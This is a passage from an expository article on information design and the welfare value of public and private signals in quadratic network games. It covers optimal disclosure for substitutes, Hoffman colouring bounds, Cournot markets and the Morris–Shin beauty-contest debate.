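In their general notation, H is the matrix of payoff coefficients. Summing the payoffs gives off-diagonal entries of −2H_ij, but their welfare matrix has −H_ij. If the free terms d_i are zero, their welfare matrix describes the game's potential rather than the sum of payoffs. Ui's 2020 working paper, on which they build, gives the same formula for a team's payoff. They write that they obtained the matrix by substituting the payoffs into the sum, which suggests that the discrepancy is a slip rather than a different definition of welfare.

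This matters for the proof, which uses the obedience condition to rewrite the objective in terms of the variances and covariances of actions alone. The coefficients form the matrix H, and a result in Ui's working paper then implies that full disclosure is optimal. If the same step starts from the actual sum of payoffs, the off-diagonal entries cancel and only the diagonal of H remains, which is the earlier identity between welfare and the variances of actions. Ui's result requires the coefficient matrix to be a positive multiple of H, and the diagonal alone is one only if the players do not interact.

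The conclusions are correct as statements about the potential, and they hold more widely than Sezer and colleagues claim, because the team argument does not require a limit on the covariances between states. In their simulation with four players, h ranging from −0.3 to 0.8, and covariances too large for their theorem to apply, full disclosure remained optimal in every case. The team argument implies this result for the potential, but by Miyashita and Ui's theorem, full disclosure cannot be optimal for the sum of payoffs unless h is zero.

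The free terms can also make the conclusion correct. If d_1 = 2θ_2a_2 − a_2², and d_2 is the same with the indices swapped, both players' payoffs equal the potential and the game is a team. Another case is the beauty contest that Sezer and colleagues use as an example. Under full disclosure, everyone chooses the shared state, so they match both the state and one another perfectly, and no other rule could do better.

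Sezer and colleagues also apply their result to firms that compete in quantities, although these firms have no such free terms. Ui and Yoshizawa had already found a counterexample. They study firms that sell identical products, with linear demand and costs and one shared uncertain state. This setting corresponds to β = −½ in the investment model. With four or more firms, suitably noisy private signals give higher total expected profit than full information. For four firms and a state with variance 1, private signals that each remove two thirds of a firm's uncertainty give welfare of 0.333, versus 0.320 under full disclosure. Ui and Yoshizawa allow only private errors that are independent across firms, and within that class full disclosure is still best for two or three firms.

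Two of Sezer and colleagues' welfare results still hold after the correction when there are no free terms and the players start with no information. Full disclosure is better than no disclosure, and it is the best public signal. After a public message, all players have the same estimates of the states, and each player's action is a fixed weighted sum of those estimates. A more detailed message never lowers the variance of such a sum, so it cannot lower welfare. The rules that beat full disclosure in the examples above all use personalised signals.

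The version accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2023 has the same welfare matrix and the same two theorems, so it does not resolve the disagreement, but the calculation does. Sezer and colleagues' results apply to teams and other games in which total payoff moves with the potential. For utilitarian welfare in the investment model, Miyashita and Ui's results apply instead.

### When the designer wants agreement

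Sezer and colleagues also consider a designer who wants the players' actions to be as similar as possible. This designer minimises the expected sum of squared differences between each action and the average action. Disclosure cannot change any player's expected action, so the best the designer can do is avoid adding variation to the differences between players' actions. Disclosing nothing achieves this in every quadratic game. Sezer and colleagues describe this as a conflict of aims, because the players want to respond to their information and their responses make their actions less alike.

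For two firms with independent states, full disclosure produces an expected disagreement of 1/(1 + β)². This is 0.44 when β = ½ but 4 when β = −½, because substitutes make each firm move away from the other.

The designer often doesn't need to hide everything, though. If both firms learn only the sum of their states, they invest equal amounts and there is no disagreement. When β = ½, this rule also gives welfare of 2, or 90% of what full disclosure achieves. In the common-value case, identical firms act alike even under full disclosure. The designer's and firms' aims conflict only over information about how the firms' states differ.

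A designer may care about both agreement and welfare, giving them weights w and 1 − w. For equally strong substitutes, Sezer and colleagues find that full disclosure is the best public signal if w is below (1 − h)/(2 − h). This limit falls from 0.43 when h = 0.25 to 0.20 when h = 0.75, and they conclude that fierce competition strengthens the case for hiding information.

That conclusion depends on the same welfare matrix. With the actual sum of payoffs and no free terms, the limit on w is ½ for every h. News about the difference between two firms' states moves their investments by equal amounts in opposite directions. With payoffs on Sezer and colleagues' scale, this news adds exactly as much to welfare as to disagreement. A designer restricted to public signals should therefore reveal both states if w is below ½ and only their sum if w is above ½, however strongly the firms compete.

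## Why is full disclosure of a shared state usually best, and when does it fail?

When all players care about the same state, news that is good for one is good for all. Suppose two farmers learn that next season will be wet. If neither affects the price the other receives (β = 0), each faces a separate problem, so the designer should tell both everything. If β is not zero, the news also changes how closely their actions move together, which can raise or lower the value of the news.

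The table shows this for two firms that share a state θ with mean zero and variance 1. In the first three rows, each firm's signal is θ plus an error and halves the firm's uncertainty. These rows differ only in how the two errors are related.

| Signals | Welfare if β = ½ | Welfare if β = 0 | Welfare if β = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error for both firms | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Independent errors | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
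| Exactly opposite errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full disclosure | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

When β is zero, only the amount of information matters. With complements, a half-informative signal is worth four times as much when both firms receive the same message as when their errors are opposite. With substitutes, half-informative signals are worth more when their errors are opposite, and are then worth more than full disclosure.

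### Why complements are the easy case

With complements and a shared state, full disclosure is best for every player individually, on any network. To see why, let D_i be the standard deviation of player i's action. The obedience condition makes the variance D_i² equal to the covariance of the action with θ plus β times its covariances with the neighbours' actions. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and θ has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by D_i therefore gives

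D_i ≤ 1 + β Σ g_ij D_j.

Under full disclosure, every action is a positive multiple of θ, so all the correlations are 1 and the two sides are equal. For player i's action to vary more than it does under full disclosure, some neighbour's action would have to vary more too, then some neighbour's neighbour's, and so on. Only part of the increase passes from one player to the next, so these increases cannot sustain one another. Therefore no rule can give any player a larger action variance, or a higher expected payoff, than full disclosure.

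The argument fails when β is negative, because highly correlated actions then reduce the right-hand side. Suppose two ice-cream sellers at the same beach both hear that Saturday will be hot. Each knows that the other has heard the forecast, so each brings less ice cream than it would if it alone knew, but together they still bring more than would maximise their joint profit. Miyashita and Ui describe this as a congestion trade-off, in which information helps the players match the state but also makes them crowd into the same action.

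### Two firms with a shared state

For two firms, it is possible to find the exact point at which crowding outweighs the benefit of better information. The firms are identical, so the search can be limited to rules that treat them alike. Write each firm's recommendation as

σ_i = yθ + e_i,

where y is the firm's response to the state and e_i is noise unrelated to θ, with variance w. Let κ be the correlation between the two firms' noise terms. Each action then has variance y² + w and covariance y with the state, and the covariance between the two actions is y² + κw. Obedience requires

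y² + w = y + β(y² + κw).

When β is negative, this can be rearranged as

w(1 + |β|κ) = y − (1 + |β|)y².

For any given response y, the noise can have the largest variance when κ is −1, so that one firm's noise is exactly the opposite of the other's. The variance of each action is then

y² + [y − (1 + |β|)y²]/(1 − |β|).

Full disclosure corresponds to y = 1/(1 + |β|), which is the strongest response that obedience allows and leaves no room for noise. Now reduce y by a small amount δ. The variance that comes from the state falls by about 2δ/(1 + |β|), while the variance that can come from noise rises by about δ/(1 − |β|). Full disclosure is therefore optimal only if

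2/(1 + |β|) ≥ 1/(1 − |β|),

which means that |β| is at most ⅓. As a function of y, the action variance is a parabola that opens downward, so if a small reduction in y doesn't help, a large one doesn't either. The cutoff is therefore exactly β = −⅓. Two firms that compete in quantities are at this cutoff when an extra unit from a rival lowers a firm's price two thirds as much as an extra unit of its own.

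Below the cutoff, the best response to the state is y = 1/(4|β|). Each recommendation then removes a share

s_i = (1/|β| − 1)/2

of the variance of θ. At β = −½, this gives y = ½ and w = ¼, so the best recommendations are

σ_1 = θ/2 + ε and σ_2 = θ/2 − ε,

where ε is normal noise with variance ¼. Suppose that θ is 2. If ε is 1, the designer tells firm 1 to invest 2 and firm 2 to invest 0. If ε is −1, the designer reverses the two recommendations. In both cases the firms invest 2 in total, so anyone who sees both investments can work out θ, but neither firm knows it.

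Both firms are willing to follow these recommendations. Each action has variance ½ and covariance ½ with θ, so a firm told to invest 2 estimates θ at 2. The covariance between the two actions is ¼ − ¼ = 0, so the firm learns nothing about its rival's investment from the recommendation and expects it to be at its average of zero. Its expected return is therefore 2, so it invests 2. Under full disclosure, a firm that learned θ was 2 would invest only 1.33, because it would know its rival was also investing 1.33. The firms have half as much information as under full disclosure but respond more strongly to it, and each action has a variance of 0.500 instead of 0.444.

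Welfare is the sum of the potential and the effect that each firm ignores. Under full disclosure, the expected potential is 0.67 and the ignored effect is −0.22. Offsetting noise lowers the expected potential to 0.50 but removes the ignored effect, so expected welfare is higher than under full disclosure.

A separate calculation confirms that no rule does better at β = −½. If S is the firms' total investment, their payoffs add up to θS − ½S². Even a single owner who knew θ could do no better than to set S = θ, which gives an expected payoff of ½. The offsetting recommendations produce exactly this total in every state. (If the state has a mean m other than zero, the firms still invest 4m/3 in total on average, where an owner would choose m. The designer can correct only how investment varies around its average.)

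Any other rule that satisfies obedience and makes total investment equal θ is also optimal. The simplest is to tell firm 1 the state and firm 2 nothing, so that firm 1 invests θ and firm 2 invests 0. Smolin and Yamashita call such rules targeted disclosure. One firm then expects to earn ½ and the other nothing, whereas offsetting noise gives each firm ¼. A designer who wants to treat the firms equally could also toss a coin to decide which firm to inform.

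For stronger substitutes, the gap between the best rule and full disclosure widens quickly.

| β | Variance of θ removed for each firm (s_i) | Correlation between actions | Welfare, best rule | Welfare, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 100% | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| −0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| −0.75 | 17% | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| −0.9 | 6% | −0.89 | 1.39 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the firms know almost nothing about the state, yet welfare is five times as high as under full disclosure. The gain comes mostly from one firm investing heavily when the other holds back. A firm told to invest one unit more expects its rival to invest 0.89 units less, which raises its return by 0.8. Information about θ has to supply only the remaining 0.2. Some information is necessary because pure noise has no effect in equilibrium, but when β is close to −1, a little information about the state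 can support a lot of coordinated noise.

Partial disclosure requires noise because there is only one state, θ. A symmetric normal rule without noise sends every player the same multiple of θ, which reveals either everything or nothing. Miyashita and Ui prove that full disclosure is the only such rule under which the players' actions reveal the state.

### More than two players

Miyashita and Ui extend the cutoff to any network in which all players have interchangeable roles, meaning that relabelling can put any player in any other's position without changing the pattern of links. Complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone else, have this property, and so do rings.

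In such a network, every player has the same number of neighbours, d. The result also depends on μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which is negative if there are any links. To calculate μ, we assign each player a number, multiply the numbers of each linked pair, double the sum of these products, and divide by the sum of the squared numbers. The lowest value of this ratio, over all choices of numbers, is μ. For two linked players, the numbers 1 and −1 give the lowest value, −1.

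Full disclosure of a shared state is optimal exactly when

β ≥ −1/(d − 2μ).

If β is lower than this, an optimal rule gives each player a noisy signal that removes a share

s_i = (1/|β| + μ)/(d − μ)

of the variance of θ, while the players' actions together reveal θ completely. The share is 100% at the cutoff and approaches zero as |β| approaches 1/|μ|, the point beyond which a unique equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. For directed links, where one player may affect another without being affected in return, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the link matrix and its transpose.

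Miyashita and Ui prove this using the dual problem, but the argument for two firms leads to the same cutoff. A player now has d neighbours, and κ is the average correlation between neighbours' noise. Obedience becomes

w(1 + |β|dκ) = y − (1 + |β|d)y².

As before, the designer wants neighbours' noise to be as negatively correlated as possible. Bilu, in *Tales of Hoffman*, shows that the ratio defining μ has the same minimum when each player gets a vector instead of a number and the products become inner products. Noise terms behave like these vectors, with variances as squared lengths and covariances as inner products, so the lowest possible κ is μ/d. The comparison between a weaker response and more noise is now between 2/(1 + |β|d) and 1/(1 + |β|μ), which are equal when |β| = 1/(d − 2μ).

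In a complete network with n players, d is n − 1 and μ is −1, so the cutoff is β = −1/(n + 1). The noise terms must sum to zero, so the correlation between any two of them is −1/(n − 1). This correlation is −1 with two players, whose noise terms can fully offset each other, but only −0.11 with ten, so noise does much less to keep ten players' actions apart.

### The link with colouring a network

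How far neighbours' noise terms can offset each other depends on a graph-colouring problem. The chromatic number of a network is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every player so that no two neighbours share a colour. It is n for a complete network with n players and two for a ring with an even number of players, where the colours alternate around the ring.

The designer can use a colouring to produce offsetting noise. With k colours, the designer can draw k equally variable noise terms that sum to zero and give each player the term for their colour. Neighbours have different colours, so their noise has a correlation of −1/(k − 1). In an even ring, players alternately receive +e and −e, so each player's noise is the opposite of both neighbours'.

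Since no method can make the average correlation lower than μ/d, it follows that −1/(k − 1) is at least μ/d, which means that

k ≥ 1 − d/μ.

The right-hand side is the Hoffman bound, h, a lower limit on the number of colours. Bilu proves it in nearly the same way, giving the players vectors that point to the corners of a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle when there are three colours). For networks whose players have different numbers of neighbours, the bound uses the largest eigenvalue in place of d. *Hoffman colorings of graphs* (2024) calls a network "Hoffman colorable" if the bound equals its chromatic number. Complete networks have this property. So do all two-colourable networks, because their eigenvalues are symmetric around zero (*Hoffman colorability of graphs with smallest eigenvalue at least -2*, 2026).

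Miyashita and Ui use h to rewrite their cutoff in terms of βd, the total effect on a player's return when all neighbours invest one unit more. Full disclosure is optimal when

βd ≥ −(h − 1)/(h + 1).

The next table applies this to several networks. Its last two columns show how much of the variance of θ the best rule removes for each player.

| Network | Neighbours (d) | Hoffman bound (h) | Cutoff for βd | s_i if βd = −0.6 | s_i if βd = −0.9 |
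|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 4 players | 3 | 4 | −0.60 | 100% | 58% |
| Complete, 10 players | 9 | 10 | −0.82 | 100% | 90% |
| Ring, 4 or 10 players | 2 | 2 | −0.33 | 33% | 6% |
| Ring, 5 players | 2 | 2.24 | −0.38 | 47% | 17% |

With the same total effect of −0.9, a player should learn most of the available information in a complete network of ten but very little in a ring of ten. Miyashita and Ui note that h is never below 2 or above n for networks with undirected links, so rings with an even number of players and complete networks are the two extremes. As a complete network grows, its cutoff approaches −1, while the cutoff for these rings stays at −⅓.

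The comparison can change if β, the strength of each link, is held fixed instead of βd. The cutoff for β is −1/11 in a complete network of ten and −1/6 in a ring of ten. Full disclosure is therefore optimal over a wider range in the ring, because each player has only two neighbours to crowd against. This holds from five players upwards. With four, the complete network has the wider range, with a cutoff of −0.20 compared with −0.17 in the ring.

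The link with colouring is inexact because the Hoffman bound determines how informative the best signals are, and the chromatic number is only an upper limit on that bound. For example, a ring of five needs three colours, and noise based on three colours would give neighbours a correlation of −0.5, but the designer can achieve −0.81 with a pattern of noise that doesn't correspond to any colouring.

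### When one player is at the centre

If the players' roles are not interchangeable, stronger substitution can make full disclosure optimal again. Miyashita and Ui found this when they computed optimal rules for a star of four players, in which a central player is linked to three outer players who have no links with one another. Applying their optimality condition to this star shows that full disclosure is optimal when β is above about −0.12 or below about −0.41, but not in between. (A unique equilibrium is guaranteed as long as β stays above −0.58.)

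Under full disclosure, the central player invests (1 + 3β)θ/(1 − 3β²) and each outer player invests (1 + β)θ/(1 − 3β²). The table compares this with telling only the outer players, who then each invest θ while the central player invests nothing.

| β | Central player's investment | Each outer player's investment | Welfare, full disclosure | Welfare, only outer players told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
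| −0.1 | 0.72θ | 0.93θ | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.45θ | 0.91θ | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| −0.33 | 0 | θ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| −0.5 | −2θ | 2θ | 8.00 | 1.50 |

At β = −0.2, all four players in the star invest more after good news. The central player's investment adds to the crowding, so the group is better off if that player hears nothing. At β = −0.5, the central player cuts investment after good news because the three outer players are expanding. The cut encourages them to expand further, so the actions of linked players move in opposite directions. The players' different positions in the star are enough to produce this pattern, whereas in a ring or a complete network the designer needs noise or unequal treatment.

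Miyashita and Ui offer this as a likely explanation but do not prove it. The numbers support it, except that the two thresholds differ. The central player's response changes sign at β = −⅓, but full disclosure becomes optimal only when β falls to about −0.41. Between these values, linked players already move in opposite directions under full disclosure, but too weakly to make it optimal.

### Markets with many firms

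In 2013, Bergemann and Morris had already found a cutoff of this kind for producers in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. They assumed a continuum of firms, each too small to affect the market alone, that share an uncertain level of demand. Firm i's best output is

a_i = r E[A] + s E[θ] + k,

where A is average output, s and k are constants, and r is the effect of everyone else's output, which corresponds to βd. Better information about demand always raises profits, but correlation between the firms' outputs lowers them because r is negative.

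Full disclosure gives the firms the highest total profit if r is at least −1. If r is below −1, so that a firm would cut its output by more than one unit if all the others raised theirs by one, each firm should receive its own noisy signal. The errors should be independent across firms and large enough to reduce the correlation between any two firms' outputs to −1/r. When r = −2, for example, this correlation is ½ and each signal removes half of the uncertainty about demand. This rule considers only profits, and consumers may gain or lose from it.

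As the number of players grows, Miyashita and Ui's formulas for complete networks converge to the same answer. The cutoff for βd approaches −1, and below it s_i approaches 1/(|β|d), which is −1/r in the other notation. With a continuum of firms, independent errors cancel out in the average, so total output still reveals demand. With few firms they do not, so the designer has to make the errors offset each other. Bergemann and Morris point out that with finitely many firms and strong enough substitution, the best signals should make the firms' outputs negatively correlated. In a complete network, this happens when β is below −½, whatever the number of players.

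Earlier studies of information sharing missed the intermediate solution because they assumed that a trade association would report the same thing to every firm. Bergemann and Morris explain that a common report that makes firms' outputs more accurate also makes them more alike, so the best choice in those studies was always to share everything or nothing.

Bergemann and Morris considered only normal signals that treat the firms alike. In *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* (2024), Miyashita and Ui allow any signals in a large population of identical players and show that some form of targeted disclosure is always optimal. When r = −2, telling half the firms everything and the rest nothing yields the same total profit as giving every firm a signal that removes half of its uncertainty. But targeted disclosure is simpler, and Smolin and Yamashita show that when it is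 optimal, it stays optimal whatever the distribution of the shared state. Offsetting normal noise is designed for a normally distributed state.

When full disclosure is not optimal in a complete network with a finite number of players, the best number to inform is 1/|β| − 1, which may not be a whole number. With three firms and β = −0.4, it is 1.5, and welfare is 0.500 if the designer informs one firm, 0.510 if the designer informs two, and 0.521 with offsetting noise. Miyashita and Ui note that informing exactly the right share of players requires a continuum of players.

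In the Cournot market that Ui and Yoshizawa studied, β is −½ for any number of firms, so it is always best to inform exactly one. With four firms, their independent errors raise welfare only from 0.32 to 0.33, but informing a single firm raises it to 0.50. That firm adjusts its output to demand as a monopolist would, while the others keep theirs constant. As the number of firms grows, welfare under full disclosure falls towards zero, but with one informed firm it stays at 0.50. Smolin and Yamashita similarly find that when investors compete for the returns on one project, its expected return is highest if only one of them learns its quality. They suggest this may help explain why venture capital deals are often exclusive.

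## Can public news about a shared state do harm when players already have private information?

So far the players have known nothing until the designer sent them signals. Under those conditions, a more detailed public message can't lower welfare in the investment model. But the firms and traders who read forecasts from a central bank or statistical office already have information of their own, and the institution can only choose how accurate its announcements will be. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that a more accurate announcement can then lower welfare, even if everyone cares about the same state and reasons correctly.

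### The beauty contest

Keynes compared professional investors to readers who enter a newspaper beauty contest and try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. Morris and Shin turn this idea into a game with a large population. Each person chooses an action a_i and wants it to be close both to the state θ and to everyone else's actions:

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄).

Here L_i is the average squared distance between person i's action and the others' actions, L̄ is the population average of L_i, and r is a number between 0 and 1. Because L̄ is subtracted, the second part of the payoff is zero-sum. People whose actions are closer than average to everyone else's gain what the others lose, so this part disappears when we average everyone's payoffs. Morris and Shin divide the result by 1 − r, which makes welfare equal to minus the average squared distance between actions and the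 state.

No individual can ignore the race, however. Each person's best action is

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[ā],

where ā is the average action and E_i is person i's expectation.

Everyone sees the same public signal y, which is the state θ plus an error. Each person i also sees a private signal x_i, which is θ plus a separate error. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and p that of each private signal. The errors are independent, and before the signals arrive people consider every value of θ equally likely. Person i's best estimate of θ is then (αy + px_i)/(α + p).

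To find the equilibrium, suppose that everyone gives a weight of k to their private signal and 1 − k to the public one. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average action is kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this into the best response gives

a_i = (1 − r + rk)E_i[θ] + r(1 − k)y.

The private signal enters only through E_i[θ], so its weight is (1 − r + rk)p/(α + p). Setting this equal to k gives

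- weight on the private signal: p(1 − r)/[α + p(1 − r)]
- weight on the public signal: α/[α + p(1 − r)].

People therefore act as if their private signals had a precision of only p(1 − r). They know that others have seen the public signal too, which makes it a better guide to the average action than its precision alone suggests. Suppose p = 1 and α = 0.125. A person gives their private signal a weight of 89% when estimating θ, 79% when estimating the average person's estimate, and 70% one step further. Morris and Shin show that this weight shrinks towards zero with each further step, and a larger r makes the later steps matter more.

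### Why a little disclosure can hurt

A person's action misses the state by a weighted sum of the public and private errors. The errors have variances 1/α and 1/p, so the equilibrium weights give expected welfare of

−[α + p(1 − r)²]/[α + p(1 − r)]².

The table works this out for r = 0.75 and p = 1. The last column shows what welfare would be if people ignored the race and weighted each signal by its precision.

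| Public precision (α) | Weight on public signal, by precision | Weight on public signal, in equilibrium | Welfare in equilibrium | Welfare with precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 33% | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50% | −1.25 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | −0.22 | −0.20 |

With no public signal, welfare is −1. It falls to −1.33 when α reaches 0.125, returns to −1 at α = 0.5 and approaches zero as the public signal becomes perfect. Full disclosure is still the best policy if it is possible, because everyone who knows θ chooses θ.

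At α = 0.125, the public signal's error has a variance of 8, and players give the signal three times the weight its precision warrants. The public error therefore adds 0.89 to the average squared error. This is more than players gain by relying less on their private signals, which reduces the contribution of private errors from 1 to 0.44.

A public announcement does more harm than good if people give it more than twice the weight that its precision warrants. Let α be the precision of the public signal and p the precision of private information. Without the announcement, people's average squared error is 1/p. If they give the public signal a weight of w, the error is w²/α + (1 − w)²/p, which is larger than 1/p when w is more than 2α/(α + p). The warranted weight is half that threshold, α/(α + p).

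Differentiating the welfare formula shows that a small improvement in the public signal lowers welfare when

α < p(2r − 1)(1 − r).

Public news can do harm only if r is above ½, meaning that the race matters more to people than matching the state. Harm is also more likely when private signals are precise, although better private signals always raise welfare in this model. Morris and Shin conclude that if there is a limit to how accurate an agency's announcements can be, the agency should either be as accurate as it can or say nothing. They cite Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile.

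### Are the harmful cases realistic?

Many readers, including *The Economist*, took the result as a warning against central bank transparency. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, Svensson (2006) accepts the model but argues that it favours transparency. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of ⅛, at r = ¾. A small improvement in the public signal can therefore lower welfare only if the variance of its error is more than eight times that of a private signal. For r = ⅝ or ⅞, the variance must be more than 10⅔ times as large.

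Svensson considers this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any single firm does, and cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. Making no announcement is better only if α is below p(2r − 1), which is always less than p, so a public signal at least as precise as people's private signals is better than none. Svensson adds that some public information always exists, so the alternative to an announcement is never complete silence.

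Players' shared prior beliefs also count as public information. Ui and Yoshizawa, whose games include the beauty contest, assume that θ is normally distributed. Their results imply that the precision of this distribution must be added to α in the condition for harm. If θ has variance 1, as in the investment model, p must be above 8 before better public news can do harm. At p = 8, private signals alone remove 89% of each player's uncertainty about θ.

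In their 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept Svensson's conclusions. They point out that the precision needed to justify an announcement approaches p as r approaches 1, and is 0.9p at r = 0.95. They also argue that the original model leaves out an important danger, that the central bank and the public may share a mistaken view.

In one example, r = ½ and two people have private signals with a common error z. The central bank can observe two signals, θ + ωz and θ plus an independent error. It can publish either its best estimate based on both or the independent signal alone. With ω = 1, the combined estimate has half the error variance of the independent signal, but publishing it gives lower welfare (−0.39 compared with −0.35) because it reinforces a mistake that people are already making.

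In a footnote, Svensson replies that ω = ½ is a more sensible case, because a central bank that averages many private signals would have that much of the common error. Welfare under the combined estimate is then −0.20, so the bank should publish it. The two policies are about equally good when ω is 0.8. Even in the unfavourable case, both are better than silence, which gives −0.50. The example is therefore about what a central bank should publish, and gives it no reason to stay silent.

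Another reply to Svensson, James and Lawler's (2007) *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, lets the central bank act on the economy directly as well as make announcements, and finds that this considerably strengthens the case against disclosure. A bank that can respond to its own information has less need for other people to respond to it. Trabelsi's (2024) survey of the debate, *Welfare fragmented information effects*, reports that James and Lawler's later work finds that more transparency always lowers welfare in this setting.

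### Is coordination worth having?

In the beauty contest, people try to keep their actions close to one another's, but society gains nothing when they succeed. Angeletos and Pavan ask how the value of information changes if coordination has some social value. In their terms, errors in public signals cause volatility (the variance of the average action around its full-information level), and errors in private signals cause dispersion (the variance of individual actions around the average).

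As a benchmark, they imagine a planner who can tell people how to use their signals but cannot pass information from one person to another. The planner's choice matches the equilibrium of an imaginary game in which people respond to the average action with strength r*, instead of the actual r. Angeletos and Pavan call r* the socially optimal degree of coordination and show that

r* = 1 − (cost of volatility)/(cost of dispersion),

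where each cost is the loss per unit of variance. In Morris and Shin's game the two costs are equal, so r* is zero and any attempt to coordinate is excessive.

The payoff in the second game is −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(a_i − ā)², twice the payoff in one of Angeletos and Pavan's examples. The best response is the same as before, so people behave in the same way. But being close to the average is now valuable in itself, and r* equals r. The table compares the two games for r = 0.75 and p = 1.

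| Public precision (α) | Volatility | Dispersion | Welfare, beauty contest | Welfare if closeness has value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.89 | 0.44 | −1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.68 | −0.20 |

In both games, a noisy announcement replaces dispersion with volatility. This lowers welfare in the beauty contest but raises it in the second game, where volatility does only a quarter as much harm as dispersion. In the second game, one extra unit of public precision raises welfare as much as four extra units of private precision. An observer could not tell which game people were playing just from how strongly they reacted to public news.

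More generally, Angeletos and Pavan find that if people would behave efficiently with full information, better public information always raises welfare when r* ≥ r ≥ 0 and can lower it only if people coordinate more than they should. Their example of investors who benefit from one another's investment has the same structure as the investment model with complements. In their example, r* is 2r, for the same reason that a single owner of two firms would double the weight β. Better public information therefore always raises welfare there, even though it can make total investment more volatile, so complementarity alone is no reason to withhold public news.

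*Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (Hellwig, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion in a detailed model of price setting. Firms sell different products and must set prices before they know how much the money supply has changed. As in the beauty contest, they give public announcements more weight than their precision warrants, and noise in the announcements can make output more volatile. But announcements also bring firms' prices closer together, which reduces the waste that occurs when price differences needlessly shift demand between products. Hellwig proves that this benefit always outweighs the harm from volatility, so better public information always raises welfare. Better private information can lower welfare because it can increase the differences between prices. A planner would want firms to rely on public announcements even more than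 they do.

These results do not rule out another kind of harm, which can occur when people would behave inefficiently even if they knew the state. In an example from Angeletos and Pavan, a quantity θ raises the private return on investment by θ but the social return by only (1 − λ)θ. Suppose θ has a variance of 1 and information removes a share s of it. Investors gain s/2 from using the information but lower one another's payoffs by λs, so information about θ, whether public or private, lowers welfare whenever λ is above ½. In that case, unlike in the beauty contest, welfare keeps falling as precision rises, all the way to full disclosure. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that this may matter for central banks if changes in firms' profit margins drive the business cycle, since these changes affect the economy in a similar way.

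### Eight types of game

Angeletos and Pavan's approach explains why information can be harmful, but it does not determine the effect of information in every game. Ui and Yoshizawa do this for all games with quadratic payoffs, identical players, a normally distributed shared state, and one public and one private signal per player. They write the part of welfare that depends on information as a positive multiple of

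ζD + ηC.

C is the covariance between two players' actions, and D is the variance of an action minus C. The weights ζ and η depend on the payoffs. Better public or private information raises C because it makes actions more closely correlated. Better public information lowers D, while better private information can raise or lower it. Information is therefore more likely to help when the weight on C is large relative to the weight on D.

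There are eight possible patterns.

| Type | Better public information | Better private information | Best combination of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| +I | Always helps | Always helps | Full information |
| +II | Can help or hurt | Always helps | Full information |
| +III | Can help or hurt | Can help or hurt | Noisy private signals only |
| +IV | Always hurts | Can help or hurt | Noisy private signals only |
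| −I | Always hurts | Always hurts | No information |
| −II | Can help or hurt | Always hurts | No information |
| −III | Can help or hurt | Can help or hurt | No information |
| −IV | Always helps | Can help or hurt | Full information |

When ζ is at least zero and η is positive, the type depends on the ratio (1 − r)ζ/η, where r is again the response to everyone else's actions. The game is type +I if the ratio is at most 3/2, type +II if it is between 3/2 and 2, and type +III if it is above 2. In a team, the ratio is 1. In the beauty contest, it is 1 + r, which exceeds 3/2 when r is above ½, the condition Morris and Shin found.

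In the investment model with everyone linked, ζ equals η and the ratio is 1 − r. Better public news can therefore lower welfare only if r is below −½, and better private information only if r is below −1, so both cases involve strong substitutes. Ui and Yoshizawa conclude that public news is harmful in the beauty contest because people's actions strongly affect others' payoffs, not because complementarity is strong. If those effects stay fixed at moderate levels while complementarity increases, the game eventually becomes type +I.

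What players are uncertain about also matters. In the public-good game described earlier, no disclosure was best when three or more contributors were uncertain about their own costs. The game is also type −I if the contributors share one uncertain cost, but it is type +I if they are uncertain about the benefit of the good.

The classification also corrects two results of Angeletos and Pavan, who state that better private information always raises total profits in large markets where firms compete in quantities or prices. Ui and Yoshizawa trace both results to errors in the proofs and show that better private information can lower total profits in either kind of market.

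### When some players matter more than others

All the players in these games have interchangeable positions. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) studies a beauty contest on a network, where people want to match the shared state and the actions of particular neighbours. Welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, so coordination has social value. Public information always helps if everyone gives the same total weight to their neighbours, but it can do harm when the network has a small, tightly connected core that other people follow.

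In Murayama's simplest example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, Ann wants to match Bob, and neither Bob nor Carol cares about matching Ann. Suppose Bob and Carol each put 95% weight on matching the other and 5% on matching the state, while Ann puts 30% on matching Bob and 70% on matching the state. The errors in the private signals have variance 1 and the error in the public signal has variance 19, so the public signal would get a weight of 5% based on precision alone. Under Murayama's formulas, Bob and Carol each give it 51%, and Ann gives it 20%.

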